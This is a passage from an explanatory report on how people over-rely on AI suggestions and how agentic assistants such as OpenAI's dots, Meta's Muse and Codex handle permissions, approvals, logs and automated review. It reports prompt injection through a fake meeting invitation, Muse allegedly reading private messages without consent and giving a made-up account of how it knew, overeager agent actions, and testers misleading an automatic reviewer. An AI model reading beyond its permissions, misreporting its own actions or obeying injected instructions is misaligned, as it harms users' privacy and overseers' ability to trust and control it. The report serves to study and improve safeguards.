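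The later studies aren't fully independent, since Jakesch and three of his original co-authors were on the team. The researchers also deliberately made the models one-sided, so an ordinary assistant might have a smaller effect, and they measured opinions soon after the task, so the effect might not last. Still, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that many people use the same model. A slight bias could therefore push many of them in the same direction, which a mix of human advisers would be less likely to do.

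### Explanations and stated confidence

People may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent rather than use it to catch mistakes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions. Providing sources worked better because it made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

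*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a series of five studies, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, if an assistant recommends a train because it arrives at 9:40, the user can check the timetable in a few seconds, but has nothing to check if the reason given is that the train "best fits your priorities".

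Telling people how confident the system is made no significant difference in the one direct test here. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) added a percentage to the explanation whenever their simulated AI was unsure, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of an AI search engine in which answers phrased with first-person uncertainty lowered both trust and agreement. That would help if the system expressed doubt mainly about wrong answers, but doubt about every answer could replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

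A more ambitious remedy adjusts the explanation to the user's level of trust. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered questions with help from a Llama 3.1 model. They saw an argument for the model's answer when their trust in it was low, and an argument for a different answer, if the model had produced one, when their trust was high.

| Users | Problem | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
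|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Rejected right answers | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust | Accepted wrong answers | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The first row is some of the clearest evidence of under-reliance, because people with low trust rejected nearly two-thirds of the right answers. Both rates improved, which few other remedies have achieved. However, the remedy requires a measure of how much the user trusts the system, and asking after every suggestion would be tiresome. Doubtful users also see an argument for the system's answer whether or not that answer is right, which could persuade them to drop a justified doubt.

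### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and pushes people to think. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

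In one design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The researchers compared these designs with others that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. The last two rows of the table are ratings out of 5.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
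|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still caught far fewer mistakes than those who never saw the AI's suggestion. Overall accuracy didn't improve, so people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, which suggests more under-reliance.

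The table also shows why turning the AI off would be a mistake. People without it did much better on the questions the AI got wrong, but they found the right ingredient less often overall and liked the task less.

People found the forcing designs more complex, though they weren't significantly less willing to use them. Those who trusted the system more or were keener to use it tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between designs, as it was for clarifying questions.

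The benefits also varied with *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys mental effort. With the forcing designs, people high and low in this trait both got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those high in it got significantly better at solving the whole problem, including the replacement. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed mental effort were also the best at resisting the chatbot, so forcing may be least helpful to the people who most need protection.

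Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested asking users questions about the AI's plan instead of making them wait. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

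Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Over-reliance was lower with these questions than with the "what if" questions, but not significantly lower than with no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, questions about assumptions even cut the odds of judging the AI's work correctly by 55%, enough to lower someone's accuracy from 60% to about 40%. The questions didn't significantly increase reported workload, but these results give little reason to add them to a product. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the group that received them had the highest rate of over-reliance.

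Answering a question before seeing an AI's suggestion may help people resist one bad suggestion, but it may not protect them from many. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad before they saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their minds in only 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, but repeated contact with it made their own judgments more biased.

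### When friction is worth the time

A 30-second wait before every suggestion would make most software unbearable, but Buçinca and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when it might be worthwhile. A quarter of their AI's suggestions were wrong, and the forcing designs reduced acceptance of these by 16 percentage points. That prevents 4 mistakes in every 100 suggestions. The waiting adds up to 50 minutes, or 12.5 minutes for each mistake prevented. The delay therefore saves time only if fixing an accepted mistake takes longer than that.

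| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Mistakes prevented per 100 suggestions | Waiting time per mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 12.5 minutes |
| 5% | 0.8 | about 1 hour |
| 1% | 0.16 | about 5 hours |

The same delay becomes harder to justify for routine suggestions as the system improves. The real threshold is probably higher than the table shows, because the calculation omits correct suggestions that the delay leads people to reject.

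It makes sense to slow users down only when a mistake would be serious. A system often can't detect which of its suggestions are wrong, but it can usually identify which would do serious damage if they were. It can suggest a synonym without delay, but it might be worth making users enter their own figure before they see a suggested dose of medicine, even if the system is wrong only once in 100 times.

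This selective approach follows from the arithmetic but still needs testing. Buçinca's and Ghosh's teams used their forcing designs on every task, so their results don't show whether people would take a rare interruption more seriously. They probably would, since people who see the same prompt many times a day can get into the habit of approving it without reading it.

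## Permissions, approvals and undo when the system acts for the user

A bad suggestion does no harm until someone accepts it, but an assistant that can send email or spend money may act on the same mistaken guess before the user sees it. Other people may then respond to what it did.

Suppose a user has two meetings at the same time, a call with a client and a project review with five colleagues, and tells their AI assistant, "Sort out my meeting conflict." The user wants to move the call because their manager is flying in for the review, but the assistant gives the client priority and chooses to move the review instead. Rejecting that as a suggestion takes the user a few seconds, but if the assistant has already moved the review and emailed everyone, the manager may have changed flights by the time the user notices.

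ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes a user who said Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions. This is useful if the user no longer wants them, but people also forget about subscriptions they still need, such as the one that stores their photos.

### What the assistant may read

The assistant needs to read the calendar to deal with the conflict. It would do better with access to email too, since the manager mentioned the flight there. Restricting what an assistant can read protects the user's privacy but makes the assistant more likely to misunderstand the user's goal.

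In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes a case where wide access worked well. While he was rescheduling a flight, his dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request on Slack that he hadn't read. The dot needed access to Slack to spot the clash, but it didn't need permission to change anything.

According to Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, a new dot has access to little except its own virtual computer and asks for other tools when a task requires them. A dot's background research is read-only, so it can't move a meeting, for example, at that stage. For custom apps in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that each user must link their own account, even if an administrator has already added the app for the whole company.

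Reading also exposes an assistant to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the assistant is likely to read. For example, a fake meeting invitation could contain an instruction to forward the user's calendar to a stranger. Assistants that read every incoming message without being asked are especially vulnerable.

### What the assistant may do alone

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a dot can do on its own. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that users can set Custom Rules to require approval for specific actions or block them. OpenAI adds a separate check before dots act, and users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

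Rules like these control types of action, but they don't specify what the user wants this time. A rule to ask before emailing colleagues would catch the mistake with the project review. A rule never to move client meetings sounds just as sensible, but it would block what the user wanted and make the dot more likely to move the review.

Meta's published design for Muse focuses on limiting the damage if the agent makes a mistake or is attacked. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Muse works in an isolated part of each user's virtual machine, away from more sensitive data, and never receives the user's real passwords. All its contact with the outside world goes through a component called Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for threats such as prompt injection. Meta also offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports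 a successful prompt injection attack that affects one user.

These are serious protections against theft and hijacking, but isolation and hidden passwords would do little to stop the assistant from moving the project review by mistake. Moving it doesn't require a stolen password, and the emails would go to the right people and contain nothing malicious. To catch the mistake, a check would have to compare the action with what the user wanted, which the assistant had already misjudged. Sheasha accepts that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", although Meta expects its design to make them rarer and less damaging.

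Even with the user's permission, an assistant may not be allowed to act on someone else's website. Amazon has denied Muse access to its site, and ABC News reports that a pop-up message from Amazon told users that "unauthorized AI" violates the site's conditions of use.

### Preview and approval

Before it moves anything, the assistant can show the user a preview of the exact change, such as "Move the project review to Thursday at ten and email five people." The user can read this in a few seconds and easily spot a mistake. "Resolve conflict?" would be useless, because the user already wants the conflict resolved.

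In OpenAI's examples, dots prepare an action and get the user's approval before carrying it out. In a demonstration described by Keverenge, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two meals with prices. After the user picks one, the dot displays the order details and waits for approval before placing the order. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes another OpenAI example, in which a dot detected that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

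The dinner example needs its second step because choosing a meal doesn't confirm the address or the delivery charge. People are also likely to be careless at this step. Someone who has just picked the noodles may assume that the rest of the order is right, like the people who checked less after answering an assistant's questions.

An approval should cover only what the user saw. If the user approves an appointment for Thursday at ten but that time turns out to be unavailable, the assistant needs to ask again before booking Friday at five.

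### Logs and undo

If the user approves a wrong action, or the rules let the assistant take one without approval, the user needs to be able to find out what happened. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users can follow a dot's work in its Activity View and pause the dot at any time.

An ordinary calendar log might show that the review moved at 10:14, but not why. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* similarly notes that traditional security logs record that a file changed, but people still have to work out what the user intended. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can therefore export a fuller record that includes the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and attempts to use the network. With such a record, the user with the meeting conflict could see that the assistant had acted on their vague request and hadn't malfunctioned.

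Undo is harder to provide than a log, because the assistant may be able to reverse its own action but not other people's reactions to it.

| Action | What undo can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a private calendar entry | The original calendar | Nothing |
| Moves the review and emails five people | The original time | Colleagues may have made other plans |
| Cancels the client call by email | The calendar entry | The client has read the email |
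| Buys a non-refundable train ticket | Nothing | The user has lost the money |
| Overwrites a document | The old version, if the system saved a copy | The user may have lost their work |

A system has to prepare for undo before it acts. OpenAI warns that a model's mistakes when changing data in other apps could cause data loss, and even a perfect log of the mistake wouldn't restore the data. A system can delay sending an email for ten minutes, but this helps only if the user checks the assistant's work in that time, and a user who delegated the task to stop thinking about it probably won't.

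### Disputes over what Muse was allowed to see

Two weeks after Muse launched, Inc. columnist Jason Aten reported that it had read his private messages. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes his account. Aten had been discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to prepare the research. The notification also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered explicitly refusing.

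Andy Stone, a Meta vice-president, disputed this, making clear that the company did not believe Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, quotes that reply from TechCrunch and describes his own test. He added code to a Mac app he develops to see whether it could read the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. The operating system blocked it, as it does any app to which the user has not granted Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling another app that had this access, but that triggered a permission request, which he thought Aten would have noticed.

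This is good evidence that Muse couldn't simply have ignored the Mac's controls, though Reece couldn't determine what had happened on Aten's computer. Aten and Meta could both be right if Aten had granted a broad permission without realising that it covered his messages. Such a permission might meet the operating system's requirements even though the user hadn't knowingly agreed to that access.

The case also shows why an assistant's account of its own actions is a poor substitute for a log. When Aten asked how Muse knew about the conversation, it said it had read his notifications, which Reece concluded it had made up. Muse's suggestion was quite good, since a columnist with a deadline might want to write about iPhones, but correctly guessing his goal didn't give it permission to use the conversation.

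In November, Reuters reported complaints about Muse that Meta employees had posted internally. According to these posts, Muse had read chats on the messaging service Signal, posted bank balances and invented purchases (Constantin, 2026, *An extreme privacy violation*). One employee said that Muse had sent a reminder to her personal phone to answer a Signal message from her sister (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). Signal encrypts messages between devices, but that doesn't protect them from software with access to a device where someone reads them.

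Meta called these isolated incidents. The posts don't establish how common such problems are, and employees may have been using versions that the public didn't have. But even if only one in 10,000 of the 10 million people who had set up a Muse by late October had a similar experience, that would be 1,000 people.

### Requests for access and requests for approval

Early testers of dots disagreed about how well permissions worked. Shipper had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages" in a few days of pre-launch testing. He found his dot too buggy to recommend, even though it had become his main way of using ChatGPT. He doesn't explain whether it kept asking for permission or failed to use access he had already given it. Those problems need opposite remedies, so his account is only weak evidence that dots ask too often. He expected OpenAI to fix many of the faults within a week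 or two.

Voorhees, who began using a dot at the launch, thought its requests for access came at natural moments and weren't annoying. They let him get comfortable with each new kind of access before he granted the next. But he found it inconvenient that he had to authorise his dot to use one of his Macs from that Mac, which meant connecting to the machine remotely first if he was in a coffee shop.

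His good experience was with requests for access, which should become less frequent once a dot has the tools it needs. Requests to approve actions don't taper off in the same way, because the assistant keeps finding new things to do. Someone's first few days with an assistant are therefore weak evidence of how they will handle their five-hundredth approval request.

### How often agents cross a boundary

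In its default mode, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands within a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer. It has to ask the user before it does anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a second AI agent answers most of these requests.

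The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. It is separate from the main agent, whose training encourages it to finish the task and which may therefore treat a request for approval as an obstacle. When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives a reason, and Codex can look for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer refuses repeatedly, the system stops the work.

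In an illustrative snapshot of use at OpenAI, Codex took 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside the sandbox and asked to take the other 720 outside it. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these requests and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. That would take two hours at ten seconds each, and if the reviewer's decisions were correct, only about one request in 103 would have been worth refusing.

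Seven refusals in 10,000 actions doesn't measure how often Codex exceeds its instructions, because the reviewer may have refused actions the user would have wanted, and it doesn't review anything that happens inside the sandbox. Codex could also misinterpret a request and rewrite the wrong function without crossing a boundary.

Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to test how well the reviewer caught dangerous actions, because such actions were too rare in OpenAI's own use. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as transferring data the user hadn't meant to share or doing something irreversible. It also stopped 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, though they considered many of the missed cases too minor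 to block.

The lower score for overeager actions makes sense. An attack often looks suspicious in itself, but an overeager action may be exactly what another user would have wanted, so the reviewer has to judge intent. Moving the project review is this kind of mistake, and a reviewer that knew only about the request and the calendar might easily approve it.

In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real actions that employees had also approved. OpenAI reasonably treats this as a measure of convenience, since a reviewer that constantly disagreed with users would be annoying. But the reviewer may have been right to disagree on some of the remaining 0.9%, because people may have approved harmful actions without reading them.

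The reviewer in these tests was GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and more powerful models did better in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company warns that using it doesn't guarantee security. These are a developer's figures for its own coding agent, so they may be a poor guide to how often an assistant would misread a request about someone's calendar.

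### Why people stop reading

When an approval prompt appears hundreds of times and the action is almost always harmless, people look for a way to avoid the prompt. Trębacz and colleagues describe three responses among Codex users. Some switch to Full Access, which removes the restrictions. Others write rules that are far too broad. For example, a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets Codex run almost any Python program. Still others approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing.

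OpenAI doesn't report how often that last response occurs. In the study of clarifying questions, people often accepted faulty recommendations even after checking them for about a minute, so people working through hundreds of approvals could well miss more.

When an assistant asks for approval less often, people have a better chance of reading each request, but some mistakes go ahead unseen. Suppose an assistant plans 1,000 actions, ten of which are mistakes, and the user catches a mistake whenever they read the request carefully. The 50 most consequential actions include four of the mistakes. If the assistant asks only about those 50, the user can catch at most four mistakes, and the other six go ahead unseen.

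| Policy | Requests | Share the user reads carefully | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 20% | 2 |
| Ask about the 50 most consequential actions | 50 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Never ask | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |

With these invented figures, asking about everything catches more mistakes than the selective policy only if the user still reads more than 36% of the requests. The selective policy also catches the mistakes that matter most. But six mistakes go ahead without the user seeing a request, and the user may find them only by looking at the log. If an automatic reviewer caught 90% of those six, the total caught would rise to nine. However, OpenAI's score of about 90% came from artificial cases, and real mistakes may be harder to recognise.

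### Deciding what needs approval

There are several ways to ask less often without giving the assistant complete freedom. They would treat the meeting conflict differently.

| Approach | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by size of consequence | Moves private appointments alone, but asks before it emails five people | It may underestimate the consequences |
| Reversible drafts | Writes the emails and pencils in a new time, but leaves the user to send them | The conflict remains if the user doesn't look |
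| Time-limited permission | Can change Wednesday's meetings for the next hour | It can still move the wrong meeting |

Basing approval on the size of the consequences follows from the action threshold, since the system needs more certainty when a mistake would do more damage. But software can recognise a type of action more easily than its effects. Moving a meeting looks minor, but someone may have booked a flight to attend, which the calendar entry doesn't show. The assistant can count the other people affected, though their number is only a crude guide to the consequences.

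OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends that when too many routine actions need review, users change the boundary of what Codex may do without it, rather than keep approving each action. It advises narrow rules, such as one that allows the specific command that runs a project's tests. A similar rule for a calendar would be "you may move appointments that involve only me". "You may manage my calendar" would be too broad, like allowing every command that begins with "python".

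Drafts work well when a mistake becomes serious only once other people see it. The user can delete an assistant's draft email about moving the project review, and nobody else will know. Codex's sandbox similarly limits the damage the agent can do during most of its work. In OpenAI's snapshot, 93% of actions needed no review because of the sandbox, a much larger reduction than any policy for the remaining requests could have achieved.

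However, the user still has to read the draft. Someone who finds 20 finished emails every morning may send them all with barely a glance, which is a form of approval fatigue. Drafts also work poorly when doing nothing is harmful. If the two meetings start in ten minutes and the user is on a train without a signal, they can't review and send the draft in time.

People also forget what they have allowed, and time-limited permissions address that problem. If Aten did once grant Muse broad access to his Mac, an expiry date might have ended that access before the conversation about iPhones. Neither OpenAI's evaluation nor the early tests of dots included expiry dates, so the case for them rests on reasoning. They suit a single task such as fixing Wednesday's calendar, after which the assistant no longer needs to change anything. They suit continuous monitoring much less well, because an assistant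 that watches for conflicts needs access every day, and a daily renewal request would soon become another prompt that people approve without reading.
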